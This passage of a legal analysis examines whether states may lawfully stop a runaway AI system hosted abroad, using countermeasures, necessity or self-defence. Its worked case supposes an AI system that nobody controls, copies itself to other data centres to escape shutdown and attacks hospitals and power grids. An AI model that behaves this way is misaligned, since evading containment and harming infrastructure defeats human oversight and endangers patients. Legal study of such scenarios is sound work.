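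A cyber operation can also be a countermeasure. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* lists fifteen states that have expressly said so and three (Brazil, China and Cuba) that have urged caution. But Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, found no state that had publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure by June 2025, although some may have taken such measures in secret.

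### What the acting state must show

Articles 49 to 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility set the conditions for countermeasures, and Rules 20 to 25 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 restate most of them for cyber operations. First, a breach must already have injured the acting state. A government that only expects the host state to fail in its duty has to wait. Austria, in a statement that CCDCOE quotes, rejects preventive cyber measures before any wrongful act.

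Article 49 allows a state to take countermeasures only to induce the responsible state to end its breach and repair the damage. The International Law Commission stresses in its commentary that countermeasures may not be used as punishment. The measure need not resemble the breach, so the acting state could freeze the host government's bank deposits in response to the host's inaction over the hospitals. The Commission thought that requiring a response in kind would reward a state for outrages that its victims were unwilling to copy.

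The acting state should choose an effective measure that lets it resume meeting its own obligations afterwards. The Commission accepts that some side effects are unavoidable and permanent, but it warns that irreparable damage to the responsible state could amount to punishment. Pausing the AI system's rented machines is therefore much easier to defend than wiping them.

Article 50's ban on forcible countermeasures rules out the strike and probably the power cut. A minority of the Tallinn experts would have allowed limited force against a state that had used force short of an armed attack, but a host that only fails to act has not used force. Article 50 also says countermeasures may not affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights, which is a further objection to a power cut that would shut down the host's own clinics. The same article protects diplomatic archives, possibly including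 embassy records that the host keeps in the data centre. Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, which is hard to judge when 40,000 customers share the building.

A countermeasure must end once the host has stopped its breach and made reparation. It must pause earlier if the breach has stopped and a court or tribunal that can bind both sides is dealing with the dispute. So a host that still refuses to act cannot end the targeted stop just by filing a case.

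Some states think these conditions go beyond existing law. In 1998 the United States complained that a draft contained "unsupported restrictions" on countermeasures (Schmitt 2014, *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations*). Brazil has asked whether the Commission went beyond codifying custom.

### Demand, notice and urgency

Before taking countermeasures, Article 52 requires an injured state to call on the responsible state to comply, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. These steps can happen in quick succession or at the same time. In the worked case, the acting state's request to the host serves as the demand to comply. In the same telephone call, the acting state could warn the host that it will pause the machines in an hour if nobody else does.

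The article waives notice and negotiation, but not the demand, for "urgent countermeasures" necessary to preserve the injured state's rights. The Commission was thinking of a government that would empty its foreign bank accounts as soon as it heard of a planned freeze. An AI system that could copy itself elsewhere if given an hour's warning presents a similar problem. Britain takes a looser view. Its attorney general said in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion is not always obliged to give prior notice, because a warning could expose sensitive capabilities.

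Urgency shortens the procedure, but countermeasures still require a breach by the host state. If the hospitals are failing and the host received the request only twenty minutes ago, the acting state probably has no right to take countermeasures, even though it faces an emergency.

### A wrong by the host, not by the machine

Only states may take countermeasures, and only against other states. Schmitt's example is the Electronic Disturbance Theater, an activist group that launched a denial-of-service attack on the Pentagon in 1998. The US military hacked back. In his view, the US response could have been a lawful countermeasure only if the group's activities violated international law and had a sufficient connection to another state. The same limit applies to a dangerous AI system, because even severe harm does not by itself make a state responsible for the system.

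The break-ins in the worked case are not the host's conduct, so its breach can only be a failure of due diligence after it received the request. Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that breaches a duty to prevent an event stays in breach for as long as the event continues, so the host remains in breach while the attacks go on. If the targeted stop violates the host's sovereignty, the host's breach excuses the violation.

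Even then, it is debatable whether the targeted stop is a countermeasure at all. A countermeasure puts pressure on a state to do its duty, whereas the targeted stop does the host's duty for it. Once the machines are off, the host has little left to do except pay for the damage. In the closest precedent, Hungary abandoned a joint project to dam the Danube, and Czechoslovakia then diverted the river on its own territory and ran part of the scheme alone. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that the diversion was a response to a real breach by Hungary. But it found the diversion disproportionate, and so did not rule on whether its purpose was to induce Hungary to comply.

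The acting state can reduce this risk by pausing the machines, telling the host at once and offering to return control as soon as the host's own agency takes over. It can then plausibly say that it is pressing the host to act.

### Where the argument fails

A host state that is trying in good faith to stop the system is not in breach. If its engineers have isolated only half of the machines so far, the acting state has no right to take countermeasures, even if the other half are still attacking hospitals. The acting state would have to plead necessity instead.

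The acting state also bears the risk of getting the facts wrong. According to the Commission, a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", because a sincere belief that the other state was in breach is no defence. Even a reasonable mistake does not excuse the acting state, though it can excuse the host. CCDCOE places the burden of proof on the state that takes the measure and notes that international courts tend to expect "clear and convincing evidence". Suppose a clock error in the hospital logs points to an innocent customer's machines, and the host makes a competent check and declines to stop them. If the acting state stops them anyway, it owes the host reparation, at least on the view that the operation violated the host's sovereignty.

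Location matters too, because a countermeasure excuses a wrong only against the state that committed the earlier breach. Suppose the AI system belongs to a company whose government ignored repeated warnings, but the servers are in another country whose government was never warned. The acting state might be entitled to freeze the assets of the company's government, but shutting down the servers would wrong the host, which has broken no obligation. If the system copies itself from an uncooperative host into a data centre across the border, the acting state has to start again with a request to the new host.

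Indirect losses in third states are less of a problem. If a foreign shop loses sales because a supplier's machines have stopped, the shop's government has no legal complaint unless the operation breached an obligation the acting state owed to that government.

### May other states act for the victim?

An injured state may lack the skills to carry out a targeted stop itself. Rule 24 of the Tallinn Manual reserves countermeasures for injured states, although a few of its experts would have let another state act at the victim's request. Delerue separates two ideas that governments often confuse. In *collective countermeasures*, a state may act at the victim's request, whatever obligation the wrongdoer broke. In *third-party countermeasures*, a state may respond without being injured because the wrongdoer broke an obligation owed to all states (*erga omnes*), such as the ban on aggression, or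 to a group that includes the responding state.

Estonia opened the debate in May 2019, when President Kersti Kaljulaid said that her country was "furthering the position" that states not directly injured may apply countermeasures to support a victim (ERR News, *President Kaljulaid at CyCon 2019*, 2019). A wave of attacks in April and May 2007 had hit Estonia's government, financial and media websites, giving it reason to care about the issue. In September 2019 the French defence ministry wrote that "[c]ollective countermeasures are not authorised". Delerue considers the two positions closer than they look, because Kaljulaid was calling for the law to change and France was describing it as it stood. In 2021 Estonia went further and listed countermeasures among the steps that states may take individually or collectively.

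Nine more states had taken a position by June 2025. The table follows Delerue's reading of all eleven.

| State | Year | Countermeasures at a victim's request | Countermeasures for breach of an obligation towards all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2019, 2021 | Called for in 2019, permitted in 2021 | Not addressed |
| France | 2019 | Not permitted | Not addressed |
| New Zealand | 2020 | Open to them in limited circumstances | Not addressed |
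| Canada | 2022 | Not permitted at present | Not addressed |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Poland | 2022 | Not addressed | Permitted |
| Denmark | 2023 | Unclear | In favour, but regards the law as unsettled |
| Ireland | 2023 | Permitted in limited circumstances | Permitted in limited circumstances |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Austria | 2024 | Not addressed separately | Permitted |
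| Colombia | 2025 | Not addressed | Permitted |

Only 11 of the 33 states with published positions address the question, and seven of those 11 belong to the Western group at the UN. The African Union and the European Union do not address it. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that Slovenia published a position in 2026 and that Estonia plans to revise its own.

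Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that allowing them is fairer, because a state with few cyber specialists cannot use its right to respond, and the states most likely to wrong it may be far more capable. They also point out that allies may use force to defend the victim of an armed attack, so it seems odd to bar them from using peaceful means to help the victim of a lesser wrong. But Article 51 of the UN Charter expressly provides for collective self-defence, and no comparable text exists for countermeasures. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that Nicaragua's alleged wrongs against its neighbours could have justified countermeasures only by those neighbours, not by the United States. Delerue thinks the answer might have been different if the United States had not used force and the neighbours had asked for its help.

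Opponents of collective countermeasures fear that a powerful government could seek out a friendly injured state and use its request for help as a pretext. James Crawford, who guided the Articles to completion, wrote that countermeasures, especially collective ones, were associated with "power politics and gunboat diplomacy".

The Articles leave open whether a state that was not itself injured may take countermeasures. Article 48 allows any state to invoke another's responsibility for breaching an obligation towards the international community, and to demand that the breach stop and the victims receive reparation. Article 54 preserves a right to take "lawful measures" for the same purpose. The Commission avoided the word "countermeasures" because it found state practice sparse and confined to a few countries. Western governments had suspended aviation or trade agreements to put pressure on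 Poland and the Soviet Union in 1981, Argentina in 1982 and Yugoslavia in 1998. But when Britain grounded Yugoslav flights without the required year's notice, it cited "moral and political grounds", which is weak evidence that it believed it had a legal right. Poland and Ireland consider that the law has since changed to allow such countermeasures. Later measures against Syria and Russia support their view, but these too were mainly asset freezes and restrictions on trade and aviation.

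Third-party countermeasures would seldom help in a case like the worked example. *Scenario 17* describes a state whose hospitals, trains and courts suffer a ransomware campaign by another state's army. CCDCOE concludes that the victim's allies may publicly blame the attacker and impose sanctions, but may not hack back, because the rule on sovereignty protects the individual state and not a common interest. A host that fails to protect the acting state's hospitals likewise seems to breach a duty owed only to that state. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) base collective countermeasures more broadly, on the ban on aggression and on due diligence obligations that they derive from it. But letting a runaway program continue is far from aggression, and even Austria, which accepts third-party countermeasures, says that cyber activities would rarely breach an obligation towards all states.

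An ally takes less legal risk if it assists the injured state and leaves the operation to that state. Canada accepts that an injured state may ask for technical or legal help, provided that the injured state alone decides how to respond. Article 16 makes a state responsible for assisting another state's wrongful act, but a valid countermeasure is not wrongful, so supplying software for one should be lawful. Under Article 6, an ally might also be able to lend a cyber unit, because the unit's operation counts as the injured state's own if the unit is placed at that state's disposal and exercises its governmental authority. No court has applied either article in this way to a cyber operation.

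### Could a threat to everyone injure every state?

A dangerous AI system might attack networks in a hundred countries or endanger every country. If that made every state an injured state, each could take countermeasures on its own behalf, and the dispute over collective countermeasures would matter much less.

States whose networks the system has seriously harmed have a fairly clear case for countermeasures, because the host owes each of them due diligence and Article 46 allows each to invoke the host's responsibility separately. States that are only in danger have a weaker case. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event happens, so a state that has not yet been harmed cannot easily claim that the host has already wronged it.

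A common danger also does not automatically injure every state under Article 42. When a state breaches an obligation towards a group of states or the whole international community, another state counts as injured if the breach "specially affects" it. A threat that all states face equally does not specially affect any of them. Article 42 also treats every other party as injured if the breach radically changes the position of all of them. The Commission had in mind agreements such as disarmament treaties, in which each party holds back only because the others do. No treaty limiting dangerous AI development is in force, but one could work in the same way, so that one member's secret breach would injure all the others.

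Without a treaty, threatened states would have to rely on Article 48. The International Court of Justice held in its 2025 climate opinion that states owe all other states duties to protect the climate. A court might one day say the same about a duty to contain an AI system that endangers the whole world. Every state could then demand that the host act, but Article 54 leaves open whether every state could also take countermeasures.

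## Can the plea of necessity justify action when no state is at fault?

Suppose nobody controls the AI system, and the host state is trying in good faith to stop it but failing. The hospitals are still under attack, but countermeasures are unavailable because no state has broken the law. The *plea of necessity* fits this situation better than any other ground because it requires neither a wrongdoer nor the host state's consent. The acting state admits that it is breaching an obligation to an innocent country and argues that it has no choice.

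Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility is worded to discourage pleas of necessity. A state "may not" invoke necessity unless its act is "the only way" to protect "an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not "seriously impair an essential interest" of any state whose rights it infringes, or of the international community as a whole. Even then, the plea fails if the obligation in question excludes necessity, or if the acting state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

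### How a discredited excuse became law

Governments had good reason to distrust the plea. In August 1914 Germany used it to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg, and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. In 1998, while the International Law Commission was still drafting the Articles, Britain objected that the rule would be open to "very serious abuse across the whole range of international relations" (quoted in Lahmann (2023), *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*).

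Britain itself had provided the best-known modern example. On 18 March 1967, the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon, loaded with 119,328 tons of crude oil, ran aground on a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. The wreck lay outside British territorial waters. After other attempts to deal with the oil failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the oil left on board. Neither the owner nor any other government protested.

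The facts of the incident support the plea better than Britain's explanation does. Britain stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else, but it gave no legal justification, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it believed the law to be. Attacking a stranded ship on the high seas is also much easier to justify than attacking a working data centre inside another country.

The International Court of Justice removed most of the doubt about the plea's existence in 1997, in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case about dams on the Danube. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build the dams but stopped work in 1989, citing grave risks to its environment. The Court accepted necessity as part of customary law, though only in exceptional cases, and said that the state invoking it is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. It rejected Hungary's plea because Hungary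 had not sufficiently established the dangers, the dangers were not imminent, and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them and had helped to bring the situation about.

Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the plea to cyber operations. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, points out that the rule turns the Commission's prohibition into a permission, under which a state "may act pursuant to the plea of necessity". The rule also omits the conditions on serious impairment and contribution, which the experts include in their commentary. Without the commentary, the rule makes the plea seem easier to use than it is.

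CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* quotes eight states that accept the plea for cyber operations: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Germany says a state may sometimes resort to "active counter-operations" when it cannot rely on countermeasures or self-defence. Sweden stresses that necessity will "only rarely be available". The United Kingdom and the United States are not among the eight.

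Norway's position comes closest to the worked case. Norway says that if an internationally wrongful cyber operation uses infrastructure in a third country, the victim may under certain conditions disrupt or destroy that operation, even if this violates the third country's sovereignty. Read literally, this still assumes that some state is behind the operation, but Norway adds that the victim need not attribute it to one. Lahmann gives the example of malware raising the pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline. Investigators trace it to a server near Moscow but cannot tell who owns the server, and the pipe may burst within hours. Norway could plead necessity for destroying the server without showing that Russia had done anything wrong.

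These positions describe a right, but Spáčil (2022), in *Plea of Necessity*, found that no state had yet invoked the plea in the cyber context.

### An essential interest in grave danger

The Commission declined to list essential interests because what is essential depends on the circumstances. The Netherlands names the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system. Germany says protecting citizens from serious physical harm is always an essential interest. The hospitals and the power grid in the worked case would qualify under either approach.

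A government cannot make an interest essential just by calling the infrastructure critical. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) gives the example of a port, which is probably essential to a country that imports most of its food and medicine by sea but perhaps not to one that imports them by road. Official labels are still useful evidence. In 2014 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States identified five sectors that all of them treat as critical, including energy and health care, so none of them could easily argue that another's hospitals were not essential.

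The essential interest need not belong to the acting state alone. The Commission's earlier draft specified an interest "of the State", but the final text dropped those words, and the commentary extends the plea to interests of the international community as a whole. A state that has not been attacked might therefore plead necessity against an AI system that endangers the whole world, even if it could not take countermeasures. No court has tested this use of the plea.

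The peril must be *grave*. The Tallinn experts take this to mean that it would destroy the interest or leave it "largely dysfunctional". Germany sets a lower threshold for interests that matter more to the basic functioning of the state. The damage need not be physical, and the Netherlands mentions severe shocks to the financial markets as a possible example. The threat also need not amount to an armed attack, as France expressly confirms.

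In the worked case, whether the peril is grave depends largely on what the AI system does inside the networks. If it disables equipment in intensive-care wards or locks engineers out of substations, the peril is clearly grave. If it only copies administrative files, the peril is probably not grave unless there is good evidence that it is about to do more.

### How certain must a distant danger be?

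*Imminent* normally means close in time, but the International Court of Justice said in 1997 that a distant peril may also be imminent if a state can establish that the harm is not "any less certain and inevitable" for being far off. The Commission requires less certainty for perils in general, accepting "a measure of uncertainty about the future" if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. One way to reconcile the two statements is to require more certainty the further away the harm is.

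That would exclude many fears about AI. A government might believe that a foreign company's next model could escape human control within five years. It could not plead necessity for shutting down the company's data centre today, because experts disagree about whether such an escape will happen at all.

The Tallinn experts would also treat a peril as imminent when a state's last chance to prevent it is about to pass, a test that some governments apply to self-defence. Schaller doubts that this test is customary law for necessity and warns that it makes early action too easy to justify. The argument would be especially tempting if an AI system were copying itself, since investigators who know which machines it is using today may not know tomorrow. But the fact that the chance to act may soon pass does not prove that harm is coming, and even Arimatsu and Schmitt, who favour the more flexible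 reading, require reliable intelligence that the operation will seriously harm an essential interest.

A dormant copy is a harder case. Schaller discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Caroline Foster to interpret imminence more generously when the doubt is scientific than when it concerns what a person will decide. An AI system fits neither category well. It may act without a human decision, but engineers cannot calculate its behaviour as they can the load on a dam. Schaller opposes extending the generous approach to unfamiliar code because the code may be either a spying tool or the first step in an attack, and mistakes could escalate a conflict.

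None of this is a problem in the worked case, where the break-ins have already begun. Arimatsu and Schmitt and the Tallinn experts sensibly hold that a state may act to stop harm from getting worse as well as to prevent it, even though the Commission wrote that in cases of necessity the peril "will not yet have occurred".

### The only way

Most pleas for a disabling operation would probably fail on this condition. Suppose the acting state stops the AI system's rented machines, and the data-centre company later shows that its night engineer would have disconnected them after a telephone call. The plea fails because the state had a lawful alternative. The Commission excludes the plea even when the lawful means are "more costly or less convenient". A state that had disabled OpenAI's servers during the Hugging Face incident would have faced the same objection, because OpenAI was willing and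 able to contain its own models.

The acting state must therefore make the request first if there is time. Article 25 sets no deadline for an answer, but the state need not wait so long that the harm becomes unavoidable. If patients are in danger on Saturday and the engineer replies that the company's lawyers will look at the matter on Monday, the company's help is not available in time.

The plea also fails if the host state is willing and able to stop the system, even if the acting state has better technicians. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that the victim must accept another country's offer of help if it would solve the problem lawfully, while a minority would have considered only the victim's own capabilities. The majority's view follows the Commission, which counts cooperation with other states and international organisations among the ways available to a state. By the same reasoning,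 the acting state should ask the developer of the underlying model for help if anyone can identify that developer.

Measures at home also count as alternatives, such as disconnecting hospitals from the internet or blocking traffic from the data centre. If the hospitals can treat patients safely offline for a day while the host's engineers work, the acting state has another way to protect them, even if it is inconvenient. But disconnecting does not safeguard the interest at stake if it would itself close the wards.

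Even when every lawful option has failed, the acting state must choose the operation that harms other states least, if it is about as likely to succeed as the others. The state therefore may not cut the power unless the targeted stop has failed or cannot work, for example because the AI system moves between machines faster than anyone can trace it. The strike could meet this condition only if neither remote act could stop the system in time.

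The operation must also have a reasonable prospect of success. Arimatsu and Schmitt do not require certainty, but they think "only some prospect" is too little when the target country may be blameless. They would ask what a reasonable state would do in the same circumstances. Suppose the AI system is already running in nine other data centres. Shutting down the tenth might give the hospitals a few valuable hours, or it might achieve nothing, and the acting state would need some evidence of which is more likely.

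A mistake about the target is hard to excuse. The Commission accepts some uncertainty about how a danger will develop, but disabling an innocent customer's machines does nothing to protect the hospitals. But if the state disabled the right machines, the plea may succeed even if the host had investigated and concluded in good faith that they were harmless.

### What the host state may lose

The targeted stop should satisfy the condition on serious impairment. The host has no essential interest in keeping a program running that breaks into hospitals, and the other 40,000 customers notice nothing. The host might reply that its exclusive authority over its territory is an essential interest. But if every violation of sovereignty seriously impaired an essential interest, the plea could never excuse one, and Norway's example would make no sense.

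The power cut is much more doubtful. Losing the tax office's website for an evening would not be a serious impairment. Losing the systems that collect most of the state's revenue for several weeks probably would be, and so would an outage that disabled the host's own emergency services. The acting state may not know which of these it will cause. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, if it is in doubt, it should assume that the impairment will be serious, in which case it may not act.

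They also treat this condition as an absolute limit. If the power cut would seriously impair an essential interest of the host, the plea fails even if the danger to the acting state is far greater. The commentary leaves slightly more room for argument, because the Commission describes the condition as a reasonable assessment of competing interests. But the Commission does not say that a state may seriously impair another's essential interest whenever its own is greater, and the text of Article 25 suggests that it may not.

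Schaller questions whether this condition is customary law. Drawing on work by Robert Sloane, he notes that states and tribunals in the older cases hardly ever weighed one side's essential interests against the other's. When Britain and the United States argued in the 1840s over a British raid on the steamer Caroline, they discussed how urgent the danger had been, not what each country stood to lose. This is a fair criticism of how the Commission used its precedents, but it carries less weight today because the International Court of Justice listed the condition in 1997 among those that "reflect customary international law". France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic have also repeated it in their national positions since Schaller wrote.

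The strike would almost certainly fail this test. It would destroy the building and everything the tax office keeps there, and it might kill people. The host state also has a major interest in not being bombed.

### If the acting state helped to cause the danger

A state cannot plead necessity if it has contributed to the emergency. The contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral", but it need not be unlawful or the main cause. The Commission made this rule stricter than the one for force majeure, which a state is barred from pleading only if the situation is due to its own conduct.

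The Tallinn experts did not think a state loses the plea merely because it failed to protect its own networks, so out-of-date software in the hospitals would not rule out the plea on its own. Lahmann suggests this may change as norms develop requiring states to keep their domestic networks reasonably secure.

The plea is harder to sustain if the AI system came from the acting state. If one of its own agencies built the system and lost control of it, the plea will almost certainly fail. If a private company did so, the answer is less clear, because Article 25 refers only to a contribution by the state. But Hungary lost its plea because it had helped create the situation "by act or omission", so a government's failure to intervene may count against it.

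The host state could argue that the acting state contributed substantially to the situation if the acting state's own regulator had been warned that a laboratory was testing a system without adequate isolation and did nothing. That argument would be much weaker if a company had lawfully published a model years earlier and a stranger abroad had turned it into an attack system. Between these extremes, a court would probably ask what the government knew and what power it had to intervene, but no court has decided such a case.

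This bar could matter most to the countries best able to carry out a targeted stop, since some of them are home to the leading AI developers. Article 25 makes no exception for innocent victims, so if an American model escaped to servers abroad and attacked American hospitals, the United States would have to explain its supervision of the company before it could rely on necessity.

### Can necessity excuse the use of force?

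Some obligations exclude the plea, either expressly, as some treaties on armed conflict do, or by implication, because states wrote them for emergencies. A data-centre agreement that required the host's express consent to every power cut, even in a crisis, might also exclude it by implication.

Article 26 also rules out the plea for breaches of peremptory norms. The ban on aggression is such a norm, but lawyers dispute whether the entire ban on the use of force is one. Schaller says that it is, and that any exception, such as self-defence or a Security Council decision, must come from the law on force itself. Arimatsu and Schmitt say that only the ban on aggression is peremptory. They reason that a peremptory norm admits no exceptions, but states may lawfully use force in self-defence, with consent or with the Council's authorisation. The usual reply is that the norm forbids only *unlawful*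 force, so these uses are not exceptions to it.

Even if Arimatsu and Schmitt are right about peremptory norms, the Commission's commentary is a further obstacle. The Commission explains that the plea does not cover conduct that other rules already regulate, and it singles out the rules on the use of force. It also leaves the legality of humanitarian intervention to those rules.

The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether necessity could ever justify force. Some thought that only self-defence or Security Council authorisation could do so, and that force by its nature harms an essential interest of the state that suffers it. The others would have allowed force on grounds of necessity in limited circumstances, because a state might otherwise have no lawful way to stop a devastating operation that no state was behind. They also noted that some cyber operations may count as force even if they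 cause no injury or destruction, for instance if they permanently stop a system from functioning.

Past cases give the second group little support. The Commission classes the Caroline raid of 1837 as a case of necessity, but the law then restricted force far less than it does now. Belgium invoked necessity for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council did not discuss it as a legal plea. Britain bombed the wreck of a Liberian ship in 1967, but the wreck was on the high seas, and nobody appears to have treated the bombing as force against Liberia.

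In the worked case, this dispute matters mainly for the power cut. The targeted stop very probably falls below the threshold of force, so neither Article 26 nor the commentary bars it. The power cut probably crosses that threshold, in which case the plea could succeed only on the more permissive experts' view. The acting state would be in a better position if it could switch off the servers but leave the cooling on. France's position that measures of necessity must "remain peaceful" plainly excludes the strike, and even the permissive Tallinn experts gave no sign that their view extended to missiles.

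### Who pays for an excused operation?

Under Article 27, the excuse can end in stages. If the AI system is gone from three of the five halls, the acting state should let those three restart without waiting for the other two.

The article leaves open compensation only for *material loss*, a narrower category than the damage the acting state would have to compensate after an unlawful act. The Commission raised the issue because a state could otherwise shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent country, a concern that closely fits the worked case. Hungary accepted in the Danube case that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner.

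Tribunals have disagreed about who bears the losses when a state pleads necessity, as two decisions in the United Nations collection on the Articles show. Both arose from Argentina's financial crisis, when the state's emergency measures caused losses for foreign investors. In 2005, the CMS tribunal held that the plea would not make the other side bear the entire cost of protecting Argentina's essential interests. In 2006, the LG&E tribunal found that a state of necessity had existed and left the investors to bear their losses from that period. But the LG&E tribunal relied on a clause in an investment treaty, and no such clause governs the worked case.

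The host therefore has a good argument for payment, especially if it did everything it could. A well-executed targeted stop may leave little to pay for, but hardware ruined by a power cut should qualify as a material loss. Compensation for the lost business of the data centre's customers is less certain, because the Commission was concerned with the losses of directly affected states and left the governments to agree on the amount.

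### A way to fill the gap, or a pretext?

Arimatsu and Schmitt regard necessity as a neglected answer to a real gap in the law. A victim may be unable to identify its attacker, or the attacker may work for no state, and the host state may be doing its best to stop the attack. They worry that the alternatives to necessity may be unavailable or more dangerous to peace. For example, weaker states that could not get help under the plea would have an incentive to call a serious intrusion an armed attack, because their allies could then join in their defence.

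Whether the plea allows such help depends on whether necessity is a justification or only an excuse. If it is a justification, the act is lawful in the circumstances and other states may assist. If it is only an excuse, the act remains wrongful and the excuse protects only the state in danger, so a helper could be responsible for its own part. The Commission's commentary does not settle the point, so an acting state without its own cyber specialists could not safely assume that an ally may carry out the targeted stop for it.

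Schaller fears that states will use the plea as a pretext for interfering with foreign networks. The plea lets them infringe the rights of countries that have done nothing wrong, and cyber incidents unfold quickly, with sources that are hard to identify. He argues that the risk of escalation would be extremely high if governments invoked the plea often.

AI makes both arguments stronger. The other grounds were not designed for a system that nobody directs. But such a system may also leave a government only minutes to judge conditions that lawyers could debate for months, and independent review comes late if it comes at all. Hungary stopped work on the dams in 1989 and did not learn until 1997 that its plea had failed. Article 25 also does not require the acting state to notify the host, whereas the rules on countermeasures normally do.

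Schaller proposes a special regime for cyber emergencies, modelled on the 1969 oil-spill convention and its duties to consult, report and compensate. Since a binding treaty would take years, he suggests starting with a political code of conduct. Consultation would add little burden for a state acting in good faith, because it already has to ask the host state and the provider for help to show that it had no other way to avert the danger.

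## Can an AI system with no state behind it trigger the right of self-defence?

If the host state refuses consent and the Security Council does not act, only self-defence could justify the strike. Countermeasures may not involve force, and a plea of necessity would almost certainly not justify a missile strike. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The acting state would have to show that an armed attack can come from something other than a state, that a program nobody controls can commit one, and that a state may use force in a country that has not attacked it. Lawyers have argued for decades about terrorist groups and the countries they operate from, but have written very little about programs.

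The break-ins must also be grave enough to count as an armed attack. Suppose they are, because the AI system has blacked out cities and patients have died. The same acts by a foreign army would clearly be an armed attack.

### Must the attacker be a state?

The restrictive reading of Article 51 relies mainly on two rulings of the International Court of Justice. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the Court considered the wall Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, which Israel defended as protection against terrorist attacks. The Court said that Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence when one state attacks another, and that Israel had not claimed a foreign state was responsible for the attacks. It also noted that the attacks came from territory Israel controlled, so the opinion may not fully apply to attacks from abroad.

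In the 2005 Armed Activities case, Uganda argued that it had sent troops into the Congo to defend itself against rebels based there. The Court rejected the argument because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congo. But it declined to say whether international law allows self-defence against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces" when no state is behind them.

Scholars disagree about how much the two rulings settle. Schmitt and Watts (2016), in *Beyond State-Centrism*, take them to suggest that non-state actors cannot commit armed attacks in the legal sense, and think critics were right to reject that view. Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, reads the 2005 judgment as leaving the question open, which fits the judgment's wording better.

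Some scholars defend the restrictive reading on other grounds, arguing that the drafters wrote the Charter in 1945 for a world of states and may not have imagined a private group strong enough to provoke a war. *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (Brunnée and Toope, 2018) cites Georg Nolte and Albrecht Randelzhofer, who argue in a leading commentary on the Charter that a private group's attack does not trigger the right of self-defence. Scholars who take an intermediate position would recognise the right only if the group's attack is attributable to a state.

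The wider reading starts from the text of the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids members to use force against "any state", whereas Article 51 refers to an armed attack against a member without specifying who must carry it out. Judge Thomas Buergenthal made this point in 2004 when he disagreed with the Court's opinion on the wall. Deeks adds that the purpose of Article 51 is to let states respond to attacks that seriously endanger their security, and a private group can carry out such attacks too.

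State practice since 2001 also supports the wider reading. The day after al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in Resolution 1368, although al-Qaeda had not acted on behalf of any state. NATO also treated the United States as entitled to defend itself. Schmitt and Watts cite American and Dutch statements that armed attacks need not come from states, and most of the experts behind the first Tallinn Manual agreed. Resolution 1368 is less conclusive than supporters of the wider reading suggest, because it mentions self-defence only in its preamble and does not specify against whom the United States could exercise it.

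States still disagree on this in their national positions on cyber operations. Germany accepts that non-state actors can commit armed attacks. Brazil says that only an attack by a state, or one attributable to a state, triggers the right of self-defence. In 2019 France declined to extend the right to attacks with no state behind them, and explained its own strikes on Islamic State in Syria as an exceptional case against a "quasi-State". Islamic State governed cities and collected taxes, which an AI system on rented servers does not do, so the strike would already be unlawful under the French position.

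More states have accepted the wider reading since 2001, particularly those that send forces abroad to fight armed groups. But too many governments reject it for the acting state to treat it as settled law.

### Can a program commit an armed attack?

Even the wider reading was developed with people in mind. Schmitt and Watts write about individuals, companies, hackers, criminals and terrorists. Deeks's examples of non-state actors are terrorist groups, rebels, other armed groups and individuals, although her definition, any non-state "entity" capable of an armed attack, might sound broad enough to include a program. The Tallinn experts who accepted that non-state groups can commit armed attacks could not agree whether a person acting alone could commit one. Treating an attack by no person at all as an armed attack would extend the concept further.

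Deeks quotes the legal scholar Sean Murphy, who wrote in 2002 that Article 51 does not specify "who or what might commit an armed attack". Lawyers for a state acting against an AI system would quote the word "what", but Murphy was writing about al-Qaeda, not about machines acting alone.

No court has decided whether an AI system outside human control can commit an armed attack, and scholars have not settled the question. The arguments below extend rules developed for other situations.

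The main argument against a right of self-defence here is that an attack requires someone who means to attack. In its 2003 Oil Platforms judgment, the International Court of Justice considered American strikes on Iranian oil installations in 1987 and 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq. The United States said it was responding to attacks on shipping, including a missile that had hit the Sea Isle City, a tanker under the American flag. The Court found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile. It added that the missile came from more than 100 kilometres away and could not have been aimed at that ship, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. The United States had also not shown that whoever laid the mine that struck another tanker, the Bridgeton, had the "specific intention of harming that ship" or other American vessels.

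If an armed attack requires such an intention, the break-ins in the worked case seem to fall outside Article 51, because no person or state intends anything by them. They would be like a flood from a burst dam upstream, which can kill thousands of people across a border even though no one has attacked them.

But the Court did not turn its remarks on intention into a general rule, and intention was only one of several problems with the American case. The Court was also willing to consider the mining of a single warship as a possible armed attack, which suggests that intention may not be required, since a mine damages whichever ship touches it. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that whether a cyber operation is an armed attack depends only on its scale and effects, not on intention. They gave the example of a spying operation that unexpectedly does severe damage.

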